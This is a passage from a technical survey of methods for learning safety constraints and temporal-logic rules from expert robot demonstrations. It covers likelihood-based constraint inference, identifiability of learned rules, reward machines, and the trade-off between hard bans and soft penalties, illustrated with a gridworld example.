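The formula does not depend on which lawful runs the expert demonstrates. Only N and p matter, and p depends on the grid. Suppose that only three runs reach a charger in time, and ignore all others:

| Run | Total reward | Probability with no rule | Probability under the water rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| water, charger | 6 | 0.67 | 0 |
| water, mat, charger | 5 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
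| floor only, charger | 4 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

The water rule removes 67% of the probability, so each demonstration gives 1.6 bits of evidence for it, and seven demonstrations are enough to justify adding the water clause. On a grid where the water lies off the direct path, the same three runs might earn 3, 2 and 5. The rule then removes only 11% of the probability, each demonstration gives 0.17 bits, and justifying the clause takes 63 demonstrations.

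A more reliable expert provides stronger evidence. With β = 3 on the first grid, a free robot would take the forbidden shortcut 95% of the time, so each lawful demonstration provides 4.3 bits of evidence, and three are enough.

For a safety automaton, p is the expected total cost E[K] of an unconstrained expert's policy in the product process. The reward does not depend on the automaton state, so a learner can compute the unconstrained policy once and reuse it to find p for every candidate automaton.

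### Likelihood alone favours the tighter rule

Suppose two rules both allow every demonstration, and one forbids everything the other forbids and more. The stricter rule has the smaller Z_φ, so its likelihood is at least as high. Maximum likelihood therefore favours the strictest rule, which allows only the recorded runs, and only a penalty on complexity keeps the learner from choosing it. Without the likelihood, the traces would give no reason to prefer this rule to one that allows everything.

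Suppose all ten demonstrations on the first grid went through the water and the mat. A rule that also forbids the dry route removes 27% of the remaining probability, which gains 0.45 bits per demonstration, or 4.5 in total. A learner whose complexity penalty is too weak would adopt this rule, although the true rule allows the dry route. For an expert with β = 3, the gain drops to 0.07 bits per demonstration, because such an expert seldom takes a worse route even when it is allowed. A more reliable expert therefore gives stronger evidence for the true rule and weaker evidence for this spurious one.

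### Greedy constraint inference

Scobee and Sastry's *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019, presented at ICLR 2020) turned this likelihood into an algorithm. In 2018, Chou, Berenson and Ozay had already inferred constraints from routes the expert passed up. They sampled runs that did better than the demonstrations and looked for the hidden constraint among the places those runs visited. The likelihood adds a principled way to rank the possible constraints, which their method lacked.

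The candidates are bans on single states, single actions, or features such as "speed above 100 km/h". Scobee and Sastry give every set of constraints the same prior probability, so nothing in the prior holds back strict rules. They point out that if any set of state–action pairs may be the answer, the best answer always bans every pair missing from the demonstrations. They therefore add one small ban at a time:

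1. Compute the policy of a maximum-entropy expert under the bans found so far.
2. For each candidate, compute the fraction of that expert's runs that would hit it at least once. This is the candidate's p.
3. Drop every candidate that some demonstration hits, and choose the one with the largest p among the rest.
4. Measure how much the new ban reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of mismatch, between the demonstrated runs and the model's runs. If the reduction is no larger than a threshold, stop. Otherwise keep the ban and return to step 1.

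Step 2 needs a change to the standard calculation, which counts visits and so would count a run five times if it spent five steps in the same cell. Choosing the best set of n bans all at once is NP-hard, but the greedy choice removes at least a fraction 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ⁿ of the probability that the best set would remove. This fraction is never less than about 63%.

If a ban removes a fraction p of the remaining probability and no demonstration breaks it, it divides the probability of every demonstration by 1 − p, so the KL divergence falls by exactly ln(1/(1 − p)). Scobee and Sastry's stopping rule requires a decrease of at least 0.1, so a ban is accepted only if it removes more than about 9.5% of the remaining probability. They chose KL divergence because it does not depend on the number of demonstrations, but this means that a ban with p = 0.05 would be rejected even after 10,000 demonstrations,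 when the evidence for it would amount to 740 bits. A description-length penalty would accept it long before then.

The method was tested on a nine-by-nine grid where the agent moves in eight directions and prefers short paths. From 100 demonstrations it found a banned feature, a banned action and banned states, in that order. It missed a ban on the up-left diagonal move, because an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely make that move. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the learned bans matched the data closely but many were false.

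In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor divided into cells one foot wide. Scobee and Sastry first learned a reward from walks across the empty floor, then inferred bans from the walks around the obstacle. The method found the obstacle in the middle, but it also banned three free cells. It left some of the obstacle's cells unbanned because earlier bans already kept the model out of them. Lowering the threshold would have added the missing cells and probably more false ones.

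Anwar and colleagues keep the same likelihood but replace the list of candidates with a neural network that outputs, for each state and action, a number near 1 if the action is allowed and near 0 if not. This network could also be too strict and mark everything outside the data as forbidden, so they add a term to the objective that rewards outputs close to 1. This term serves the same purpose as the complexity penalty.

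### What changes when the wind blows

With wind, a run's reward depends partly on luck. A run on which no gust blew may score well, but the robot could not choose to have no gusts, so a formula that makes lucky runs more likely misdescribes its choices. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, use maximum causal entropy instead, in which each choice depends only on what has happened so far. The expert's policy π comes from a calculation that runs backwards from the last step:

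$$Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V_{t+1}(s')\big], \qquad V_t(s) = \log \sum_{a \text{ allowed}} e^{Q_t(s,a)}, \qquad \pi_t(a \mid s) = e^{Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)} .$$

This is the ordinary calculation of the best policy, with a smooth maximum in place of the maximum. The factor 1 − p gives way to a ratio F, which compares e^V at the start with and without the rule. Each demonstration's likelihood rises by 1/F on average, although gusts push single runs above or below that figure. McPherson and colleagues show that F follows its own backward recursion, where π is now the policy without the rule:

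$$F_t(s) = \sum_{a \text{ allowed}} \pi_t(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\log F_{t+1}(s')\big]\Big).$$

Without wind, this reduces to the probability that a free expert keeps the rule, which is 1 − p. With wind, it takes a geometric mean over the outcomes of each action. If an action leads with equal chance to two cells where F is 0.9 and 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.3, while the arithmetic mean is 0.5. If any outcome has F = 0, the geometric mean is 0, so a strict ban, like a budget of zero, excludes every action with any chance of a breach.

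McPherson and colleagues therefore allow some risk of entering a banned state. They give each state x a limit ψ(x) and allow an action only if its chance of leading directly to x is at most ψ(x). The limit applies to each step, not to the whole run, so with a limit of 0.05 the robot may walk above lava for ten steps even though its chance of falling in on the way is 27%.

The tightest limit that no demonstration breaks again has the highest likelihood, so the algorithm sets ψ(x) to the largest risk any expert took, but keeps it high enough that every neighbouring cell has at least one allowed action. In the running example, every action above lava carries a risk of at least 1/32, so the learned limit cannot fall below 1/32. The method could learn that the robot must not steer into lava, but not that it must stay off the cells above.

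Their experiment used 100 simulated demonstrations on a grid where one move in ten slips in a random direction. The first five bans the algorithm added were correct. The sixth was false and lay on the edge of the area the demonstrations covered, while true bans outside that area remained undiscovered. All limits were fixed at 0.25, so the test does not show whether the method can learn an expert's tolerance for risk.

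### Cheaper routes as counterexamples

A robot arm has continuous joint angles, so nobody can sum over all its runs. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, avoid the sum by assuming that the expert minimises a cost, such as path length, while obeying an unknown LTL formula. They reject any formula under which the expert's path would be wasteful. Each label is true in box-shaped regions, and the method can learn where the boxes are as well as the formula.

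To place the boxes, they use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at any path that no small change can improve without breaking a constraint. For a cost c and one hidden constraint g(x, θ) ≤ 0, where θ gives the edges of the box, and leaving out the constraints the learner already knows, they are

$$\nabla c(x) + \lambda \nabla g(x,\theta) = 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda\, g(x,\theta) = 0 .$$

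Either the multiplier λ is zero and no small change would improve the path, or the path touches the edge of the box. For example, a shortest path bends only where it touches an obstacle, so a bend on a floor that looks open means that the edge of a hidden obstacle passes through that point. The learner is given the path and the cost, and solves for θ and λ. If the expert's path is not quite optimal, the learner looks for the box that comes closest to satisfying the equations.

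These conditions cannot settle the logical structure, because the formula "true" is also consistent with every demonstration. For that, Chou and colleagues use a stronger assumption, that no run obeying the true formula is much cheaper than the expert's:

1. Find a formula of the current size that every demonstration satisfies and every run on a list of violations breaks. The list starts empty.
2. Search for a run that satisfies this formula and costs less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ, where δ is a bound on how wasteful the expert is.
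3. If there is such a run, it must break the true rule. Add it to the list and return to step 1.
4. If there is none for any demonstration, output the formula. Whenever step 1 finds no formula, increase the size by one.

In the running example, the first candidate might be "never lava". The search then finds a run that steps straight from the water to the charger and reaches it sooner than the expert did, so "w c" goes on the list of violations. This negative example would have blocked the bad merge when learning from traces, and no robot had to break the rule to produce it.

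The procedure assumes a maximum-entropy expert with a very large β. A better route that the expert passed up has p close to 1, so one demonstration is enough to show that it was forbidden, while a worse route has p close to 0, so its absence proves nothing. The learner also starts from short formulas, so it tends to permit too much. It misses bans that never forced the expert onto a worse route, and bans that made the route only slightly worse. With δ = 0.1 and a 20-step demonstration, a forbidden shortcut must take fewer than 18.2 steps to be detected.

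Chou and colleagues prove that the loop returns the shortest formula that explains the demonstrations, if their language contains one and step 2 finds a run that scores better on the expert's goal whenever such a run exists. The planner they use for complicated robots can miss such a run, and the loop may then accept a formula that is too weak.

They also use a local test called spec-optimality to rule out many formulas before the slow search for lower-cost runs begins. The test switches off a label that holds at one step of the demonstration, such as "at the coffee machine", and checks whether the path's cost could then drop. If it could, the formula must be one that the altered path would break.

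In one experiment, a simulated robot had to visit a mug, a coffee machine and a goal in that order. From one demonstration, the method did not learn that the coffee machine comes before the goal, because the most efficient path visited them in that order anyway. The method recovered the full formula when given another demonstration on a second floor plan, where this order made the robot double back.

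Another experiment comes closer to a safety rule with memory. A simulated arm with seven joints had to press a tap's button, take a cup and bring it to a customer, keeping the cup upright once it had grasped it. Chou and colleagues recorded two human demonstrations in virtual reality and set δ to 0.7, so that only runs below 59% of the demonstrated cost counted as counterexamples. The first candidate formula required the cup to be upright only once the arm reached the customer, and the planner found a lower-cost run that tilted it on the way. The second fixed this but let the arm press the button and take the cup in either order. The third was correct. Each round took about 30 minutes.

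The journal version, *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson), adds a test on a real arm that packs soup into a box, delivers the box upright, and then delivers a packet of crackers. From one virtual-reality demonstration and 15 labels, nine of them irrelevant, the method found the true formula on its 14th attempt, after five minutes. The arm then did the task in a room with different furniture. The search was fast partly because the experimenters supplied special operators suited to the task and allowed exactly as many copies of them as the true formula uses, plus one spare "eventually". Without this help, the method would have had far more formulas to consider.

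If the bound δ is too small, the loop may label a lawful run as a violation merely because the expert was wasteful, making the learned rule too strict. Chou and colleagues estimate δ by having the expert repeat the task and fitting a statistical distribution to the costs. In a simulated test with 25 repetitions, their estimate was 0.008, slightly above the true value of 0.007, which is the safer direction for an error.

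### Counterfactual runs without unsafe data

Chou's method needs equations for how the robot moves. In October 2026, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, dropped this requirement. Their method, CF-KKT, uses only lawful expert data and a known reward, and represents the constraint as a neural network. It works as follows:

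1. Train a model on the expert's data to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. Take a short stretch of a demonstration, add random noise to the expert's actions, and let the model predict where the robot would have gone.
3. Add up the reward along the way plus an estimate of the reward still to come, and compare this with the model's prediction for the expert's own actions.
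4. Treat every altered run that scores higher as a violation, and train the network to mark its states as forbidden, on average along the run.
5. At the same time, train the network to satisfy a simplified version of the KKT conditions on the expert's data.

Step 4 relies on a short proof. If the expert is globally optimal and an altered run does better from the same starting point, the altered run must break the constraint, since otherwise the expert could have followed it. The estimate of future reward matters because a run may gain in the short term by heading into a dead end. The proof assumes exact predictions, but both the model and the estimate contain errors, so Zhang and colleagues treat a higher score as a practical guide.

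In four simulated mazes, CF-KKT identified the forbidden areas more accurately than ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from stored data but needs runs that may break the constraint. The overlap between the learned and true forbidden areas, as a share of their combined area, averaged 0.71 for CF-KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE.

They also trained policies under the learned constraints on five simulated walking and running tasks. CF-KKT cut violations by 35% to 97% compared with ICSDICE, although ICSDICE's training data included 200,000 extra transitions from worse policies. On one task, a four-legged robot spent 15 of 1,000 steps in violation instead of 82. Reward rose on two tasks and fell somewhat on the other three as a trade-off for the extra safety.

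The CF-KKT network takes in only the current state and action, so, like the method of Anwar and colleagues, it could not learn the water rule, which depends on history. Averaging along the run would cause a further problem for rules with memory. Zhang and colleagues justify averaging by observing that most states on their selected runs were forbidden, whereas a robot that charges while wet breaks the water rule only on the step where it reaches the charger. The argument from the expert's goal still holds for rules with memory, because any complete run that beats the best lawful one must break the rule.

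## Which rules could not be told apart even with perfect data?

More demonstrations help when the expert rarely takes a route that reveals the rule, but not when two rules lead the expert to behave in exactly the same way. To separate these problems, suppose the learner has perfect data, meaning it knows the exact probability of every action the expert might take, in every cell and after every history. Any rules it still cannot tell apart are not identifiable on that grid, and recording more demonstrations there will not distinguish them.

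### Rules that allow the same complete runs

On a grid without lava, an expert who obeys "never lava" behaves identically to an expert with no such rule, because neither can enter lava. The same is true if all the lava is behind a wall that the robot cannot pass. On a grid with water and chargers but no mats, nobody could distinguish the water rule from "after water, never charge again".

Beyond these cases, how much a learner can infer from perfect data depends on the expert. Without wind, a maximum-entropy expert takes every allowed run with some probability and never takes a forbidden one, so perfect data show exactly which complete runs the rule allows on that grid, and the learner does not need to know the reward. An expert who always takes the best run reveals much less. If that run is a dry walk to the charger, the learner cannot tell from any number of recordings whether the water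 rule exists.

Two safety rules can also agree on every complete run and disagree about unfinished ones. Suppose a robot that steps onto a slope always slides down into lava. "Never touch lava" and "never touch lava or the slope" then allow the same complete runs, since every run that touches the slope ends in lava.

In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this. The backward reachable tube of a set of failure states contains those states and every state from which the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding them under the worst possible disturbances. An expert who must avoid the failure states never enters the tube, because it could not be sure of avoiding failure from there, and an expert who must avoid the tube never fails. Both choose from the same policies, so they behave alike. Qadri and colleagues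 also prove that an ideal learner watching a maximum-entropy expert recovers the tube rather than just the failure states, because it marks as forbidden every state that an unconstrained agent would visit and the expert never does.

The wind creates such a tube in the running example. If a robot is k cells above lava, k gusts in a row will push it in with probability (1/32)ᵏ, whatever it tries. An expert with a budget of zero therefore stays out of the whole column above a lava cell, and its behaviour fits "never enter this column" and "never lava" equally well. On a grid without wind, the column rule would forbid harmless routes.

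Qadri and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car steering around a circular obstacle, with an agile version and a sluggish version that had weaker controls. They ran an existing constraint-learning method on about 200 demonstrations. The learned regions resembled the tubes they had computed separately, and the sluggish car's tube was larger. According to their analysis, an agile car that respects the sluggish car's region takes needless detours. They propose learning a region under each of several dynamics and keeping only the states forbidden under all of them.

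A learner that uses labels avoids much of this ambiguity because it cannot express the alternative rule. The cells above lava are plain floor, so an automaton over w, d, c and l could forbid them only by forbidding all plain floor. The ambiguity returns if the cells above lava happen to share a label. For example, if all the water on the grid lies above lava, "never lava, never water" fits the zero-budget expert's behavior as well as "never lava" does.

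### Inferring memory from behaviour

A learner must also work out how much memory the rule requires. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) determine what a learner can recover if it sees neither the rewards nor the automaton's state. They study reward machines, which are automata that output a reward, possibly negative, on each transition. A safety automaton becomes a reward machine if it outputs a negative reward on entering Violated. They call the machine's states nodes to distinguish them from the environment's states.

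Their expert acts in the product process and maximises discounted reward plus the entropy of its choices. It knows the current node u, while the observer sees only the cell s and the sequence σ of labels so far. Everything the observer could learn is in the prefix tree policy, which gives the expert's action probabilities for each cell after each label sequence that can lead there:

$$\pi_{\text{PTP}}(a \mid s, \sigma) = \pi\big(a \mid s,\, \delta^*(u_0, \sigma)\big).$$

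Here π is the expert's policy in the product process, and δ*(u₀, σ) is the node that the machine reaches from its start node u₀ after reading σ.

Two reward machines are policy-equivalent on a labelled grid if their optimal policies induce the same prefix tree policy. Even perfect demonstrations on that grid could not distinguish them, so a learner can at best recover a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one. Equivalence depends on the grid. For example, two machines that differ only in how they treat lava are equivalent on a grid without lava.

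Differences in behaviour can show that two histories lead to different nodes. Suppose the robot is on a floor cell beside a charger. If it has crossed only plain floor, it usually steps onto the charger, but if it has just come off the water, it usually turns towards the mat. The cell and the available actions are the same in both cases, so if the two label sequences led to the same node, the right-hand side of the equation would be identical for both. They must therefore lead to different nodes. The expert's policy can thus show that two automaton states must be kept separate, which compliant traces alone can never do. However, identical behaviour does not prove that two nodes are the same.

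The algorithm uses this inference as follows:

1. Collect every pair of label sequences, up to some length l, after which the expert acts differently in the same cell. Shehab and colleagues call these pairs negative examples, although neither sequence has to break a rule.
2. Ask a SAT solver for a machine with one node in which the two sequences of every pair end in different nodes.
3. If there is no such machine, allow one more node and ask again.
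4. Once the solver finds a machine, use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on the product process to find rewards that make the observed policy optimal.

### How deep the data must go

An expert might reveal a difference only after a very long history, so it is not obvious that any finite l is enough. Shehab and colleagues prove that one is. If the environment has |S| states and the true machine has at most u_max nodes, then

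$$l = |S|\,u_{\max}^2$$

is enough for the algorithm to return a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one.

The proof cuts loops out of long runs. Suppose the learned machine separates every pair of sequences up to length l, but sends both sequences of some longer pair to the same node. For each sequence, we can run the true and learned machines side by side and record the cell, the true node and the learned node at each step. At most |S| · u_max · u_max combinations are possible, so any longer run repeats one. Cutting out the steps between the two occurrences leaves the final combination unchanged, and we can repeat this until neither run is longer than l. The shortened runs still end in the same cell and at the same learned node, but at true nodes where the expert acts differently. The learned machine therefore fails to separate a pair within the limit, which contradicts the assumption.

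For the robot, with 64 cells and three automaton states, the bound is 64 × 9 = 576 steps. With five possible labels per step, there could be more than 10⁴⁰² label sequences of that length, so nobody could collect the full policy to that depth. In the experiments by Shehab and colleagues, much shorter histories were enough:

| Task | States | Node limit | Depth that guarantees success | Depth used | Machines that fit |
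|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol four rooms in order | 16 | 4 | 256 | 6 | 6, all renamings of the true one |
| Patrol with a hallway between rooms | 9 | 4 | 144 | 9 | only renamings of the true one |
| Stack blocks in three configurations in order | 60 | 3 | 540 | 9 | 2, both renamings of the true one |
| Stack blocks while avoiding a bad configuration | 60 | 4 | 960 | 8 | more than 1,000 |

The hallway task has fewer states than the plain patrol, and so a smaller bound, but it needed deeper data. The robot has to cross the hallway (H) between rooms, so the shortest label sequence that reaches the last node grows from A, B, C to A, H, B, H, C. The depth a learner needs therefore depends on the distance between informative labels on the map as well as on the number of cells.

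A learner can sometimes determine that it has enough data. If the node limit is correct, the true machine always fits the data, so once all the machines that fit are policy-equivalent to each other, any of them is policy-equivalent to the true one. In these experiments, however, the algorithm received the expert's exact probabilities. With recorded runs, it would have to estimate them and could mistake sampling noise for a change of node. Shehab and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

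### A violation that looks like success

In the last task in the table, the robot has three blocks and three piles. It must build configuration a and then configuration b without passing through a bad configuration, d. If it succeeds, it enters a success node and gets a reward of 1 on every step from then on. If it passes through d, it immediately gets a reward of 0.2, enters a failure node and gets no further reward.

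No action in the success node or the failure node changes the reward. A maximum-entropy expert therefore acts uniformly at random in both, and its behavior from then on does not reveal whether the run passed through d. With a limit of four nodes, more than 1,000 machines fit the data. An arrow that ends in the success node could end in the failure node instead, or vice versa, as long as the rewards on the arrows are adjusted to match. With a limit of three nodes, the algorithm finds a smaller machine that also fits.

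The smaller machine can merge success and failure because rewards can be attached to the arrows. At the experiment's discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step forever is worth 10. A machine that gives a reward of 10 on reaching b, 0.2 on reaching d, and nothing afterwards gives the expert the same incentives. The expert's preference for b over d still shows before it reaches either, but no node means "violated". If an engineer read the machine as a safety automaton, marking the final node as violated would forbid the robot to finish its task, while marking it as accepting would allow the robot to pass through d.

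For the water rule, whether Violated shows up as a separate state depends on what the expert does after a breach. If the expert charges while wet by mistake and then goes to the mat as usual, its behaviour after the breach looks the same as that of a robot that is still wet. If every recording stops at the breach, there is no later behaviour to compare, and a perfect expert never breaches the rule at all. Demonstrations therefore cannot be relied on to show that a violation is permanent. Permanence comes from the definition of a safety rule, so a learner can build in one state that no run can leave and penalize entering it. The learner still has to infer which transitions lead there, and what the expert avoids is evidence about that.

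### When nobody supplies the labels

All of this assumes that the learner is told which cells are water, mats, chargers and lava. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes that assumption. The learner sees only sequences of cells and the expert's action probabilities after each one, and must work out both the reward machine and the labelling function.

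The same argument works with cell sequences in place of label sequences. If the expert acts differently in the same cell after two different paths, those paths must lead to different nodes. The SAT problem needs extra variables that record each cell's label, and a constraint that gives every cell exactly one label. The same depth, |S| · u_max², is enough because the loop-cutting proof already tracks the robot cell by cell.

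In one test, a simulated robot on a four-by-four warehouse grid moved back and forth between a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding four danger cells. More than 150,000 combinations of machine and labelling fitted the data when histories were three steps long, but only 12 did at nine steps, and all 12 were the true answer under different names. The algorithm gave one label to the pickup point, one to the drop-off point, one to the danger cells and one to all the other cells. It grouped the danger cells from behaviour alone, but a person would still have to decide that their label means danger.

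This result used exact policies on a 16-cell grid, and the volume of data was already a problem. In a second task on a grid of the same size, about 414 million pairs of histories had different behaviour at depth nine, and storing them took almost 25 gigabytes. Shehab and colleagues reduced the amount of data by choosing which histories to query.

Learned labels also do not carry over to other grids, because the labelling function covers only the cells of the grid it was learned on. Finding four dangerous cells in this warehouse does not identify the cells to avoid in another, unless the learner can connect the label to something the robot's sensors would detect there.

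### A ban or a large penalty?

Even with the right states and labels, a learner may be unable to tell whether the expert obeys a constraint or simply dislikes something. The two are closely related mathematically. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under mild conditions an expert who maximises reward r within a budget on cost k behaves exactly like an expert with no budget who maximises

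$$r(s,a) - \xi\,k(s,a)$$

for some fixed price ξ ≥ 0. The entropy term, or another strictly convex one, makes the best policy unique, so the match is exact.

Their smallest example has one state and two actions, which we can treat as a robot choosing between two chargers. Charger A is worth 0 and charger B is worth 2, and a rule limits B to three quarters of the robot's choices. Without the rule, a maximum-entropy expert would choose B 88% of the time, since e²/(1 + e²) = 0.88. With the rule, it chooses B exactly 75% of the time. An expert with no rule who values B at 1.10 also chooses it 75% of the time, since e^1.10 is about 3 and 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75. The difference between the two values of B, 2 − 1.10 = 0.90, is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier.

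An observer who doesn't know about the cap would conclude that B is worth 1.10, while one who does can conclude only that B is worth at least 1.10, because any higher value leads to the same 75% use of B. If someone removes the cap, the expert's use of B rises to 88%, but a robot trained on the value of 1.10 still uses B 75% of the time.

Without constraints, perfect data from a maximum-entropy expert determine the reward up to potential shaping, which assigns a number η(s) to each state and adds η(s) minus the discounted expected η of the next state to the reward. Over a long run these terms cancel except for η of the starting state, so they never change which policy is best. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that an active constraint, one the expert meets with equality, adds ambiguity because any non-negative multiple of its cost can be added to the reward without changing the expert's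 behaviour. They also prove that a learned reward carries over to nearby dynamics and arbitrary budgets only if it matches the true reward up to a constant.

They tested this on a 36-cell grid with two limited areas, learning the reward with and without knowledge of the limits. The best cells gave a reward of 0.5 per step. When they lifted the limits, a policy trained on the reward learned without that knowledge fell short of the best policy by 0.29 or 0.59, depending on the form of the reward. With knowledge of the limits, the shortfall was below 0.002. Their learner was given the constraint and had to learn the reward, which is the reverse of learning a rule. A learner that is given the reward can subtract it from the penalised reward to get the penalty, but shaping terms may still be mixed in. The scale of the cost also remains unknown, because doubling both the cost and the budget leaves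 the constraint the same.

A budget of zero differs in principle from a finite penalty, because a maximum-entropy expert with a finite penalty would still occasionally take a forbidden run. In practice, a large penalty is enough to hide the difference. On the grid where the forbidden run (water, charger) earns 6 and the two lawful runs earn 5 and 4, an expert with a penalty of 10 for charging while wet takes the forbidden run about once in 11,000 runs, so a few hundred demonstrations would look like demonstrations of a ban. On a grid where the forbidden run earned 16 and the lawful runs earned the same as before, the same expert would take the forbidden run 67% of the time.

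### Is plain inverse reinforcement learning enough?

This equivalence has led to a debate about whether learning constraints needs special methods. The usual approach solves three nested problems: find a cost, find a multiplier that enforces the budget, and find the best policy under both. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth argue in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the multiplier is redundant, because a learner that can scale its cost by any positive number can include the multiplier in the cost. This leaves two nested problems, equivalent to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with the known reward plus a learned penalty.

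Hugessen and colleagues compared this approach with a later implementation of the method of Anwar and colleagues on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay out of part of the track. Their basic version broke the constraints significantly less often by most measures. An improved version also earned significantly more reward before the first violation. Results varied widely between the five random seeds, and the two methods used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so they do not claim that theirs is always better. They claim that the learned cost could serve as a constraint on a new task after rescaling, but they trained and tested in the same environments.

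Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, agree that the simpler approach, learning a penalty, is faster than learning a ban. Their upper bound on the number of samples it needs is smaller by a factor of (1 − γ)², so at γ = 0.99 it is 1/10,000 as large. They object that a penalty may not carry over to a new environment. In their example, an unsafe path has a reward of 2 and a safe one has a reward of 1. The expert takes the safe path, which a penalty of 1.5 on the unsafe path explains by reducing its reward to 0.5. In a new environment, the unsafe path has a reward of 2.5 and the safe one 0.5. The same penalty reduces the unsafe path's reward only to 1, so it is still preferred, whereas a learned ban would rule it out.

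For hard constraints, they prove that a cost learned as a constraint always keeps the agent away from actions that are forbidden and tempting in both environments. Their description of the costs that fit the data builds on *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2025). It penalises an action the expert avoids only if that action would have earned more than the expert's own choice. The learned constraint may therefore not include a ban on a route that was unattractive in the original environment, even if that route earns a high reward in a new one. The guarantee fails for soft constraints because a new environment can also offset the cost, although changes in the reward alone cannot.

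Yue and colleagues learned penalties and constraints in four grid worlds, then applied them to versions with a larger reward at the goal and more random movement. The policies produced with the penalties entered forbidden cells, while those produced with the constraints kept violations near zero and earned about as much as the expert.

The two groups disagree less than it seems, because Yue and colleagues kept the penalty at its original size when they moved it, whereas Hugessen and colleagues propose turning it back into a constraint before moving it. In the example with two paths, treating any penalised state as off limits would recover the ban. The conversion is harder when the learned penalty is a neural network with small values almost everywhere, or when shaping terms have spread the penalty over harmless cells. The learner then has to choose a threshold and may forbid too much.

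With a safety automaton, the cost of entering Violated is fixed in advance, so only the budget is unknown. If the budget constrains the expert, the expert's breach rate equals the budget. Otherwise, the rate is only a lower bound on it. Fixing the cost does not show whether the expert was following a ban or a preference. The learner will infer the same automaton from an expert who dislikes charging while wet and one who must not do it, until it has demonstrations from a grid where the shortcut is worth much more.

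## How do algorithms search the space of formulas and automata?

Even when the expert's behaviour is enough to identify the true rule, an algorithm still has to find it. Checking every safety automaton is practical only when there are few labels and states, and a learner does not know in advance how many states it needs. Automata are also hard to improve gradually. A transition either leads to Violated or does not, so a learner cannot adjust it slightly and check whether the fit improves, as it can with the weights of a neural network.

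The methods in this section propose a candidate, compute how a rational agent pursuing it would behave, and score the candidate by how well this behaviour matches the demonstrations. Unlike greedy constraint inference, these methods do not start from a known reward. Their agent receives a fixed reward λ if its complete run satisfies the candidate and nothing otherwise, so the candidate has to describe the whole task, including the goal. The robot's task is to eventually reach a charger while obeying the lava and water rules.

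### Description length plus surprise

In 2021, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues wrote down an objective that earlier methods had used in looser forms. They assign each candidate φ an energy, and the learner looks for the candidate with the lowest one:

$$U(\varphi) = \operatorname{size}(\varphi) + \theta\, h(\varphi), \qquad h(\varphi) = -\sum_{i} \ln \Pr(\xi_i \mid \pi_\varphi).$$

Here size(φ) is the description length, π_φ is the policy of a maximum-entropy expert pursuing φ, and h(φ) is the surprise of the demonstrations ξᵢ under that policy. The weight θ sets how much surprise counts relative to length. If the probability of a task given the data is proportional to e^(−U), the task with the lowest energy U is also the most probable.

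For example, a robot that picks one of four directions at random takes any particular ten-step route with probability 4⁻¹⁰, ignoring wind, which is a surprise of 13.9 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If an agent pursuing some candidate would take each of those steps with probability 0.7, the surprise drops to 3.6 nats. With θ = 1, the candidate then scores better than "any run will do" if its description is less than 10.3 nats longer.

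### Comparing the expert with random behaviour

In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) infer LTL formulas from runs in a known MDP. They look for formulas that the expert violates much less than a random agent would. Their violation score is the fewest steps one would have to delete from a run to make the rest satisfy the formula, with later steps discounted. Unlike a yes-or-no test, this score distinguishes a brief lapse from constant violation. Under "never lava", a run with two steps on lava scores at most 2. They treat this score and the formula's length as separate objectives, and use genetic search to find formulas that no other formula beats on both.

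In Kasenberg and Scheutz's first test, an agent should always be in a good state, but its action "try" gets it there only 1% of the time. The three demonstrations reached the good state once in total. When the researchers scored formulas by the states the expert visited, 18 of 20 searches returned "always false", a formula that nothing satisfies, and the other two returned the correct formula, "always good". When they scored formulas by the expert's actions, all 20 searches returned "always good". A learner that ignores actions cannot distinguish what the expert attempted from what the environment caused.

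The second test used a vacuum-cleaning robot in a problem with 77 states. All 20 searches returned "the room is always clean" and "the room is always eventually clean", and none recovered the more complicated formula that produced the demonstrations. The simpler formulas generate the same behaviour, so Kasenberg and Scheutz consider them arguably better descriptions. With the action-based score, this small problem took about nine hours.

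Also in 2017, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues found a score that needs only two numbers per candidate: the share φ̄ of demonstrations that satisfy it, and the probability φ̃ that random actions would satisfy it. If φ̄ is at least φ̃, the log-probability of the candidate given N demonstrations is, up to a constant,

$$N\left[\bar\varphi \ln\frac{\bar\varphi}{\tilde\varphi} + (1-\bar\varphi)\ln\frac{1-\bar\varphi}{1-\tilde\varphi}\right].$$

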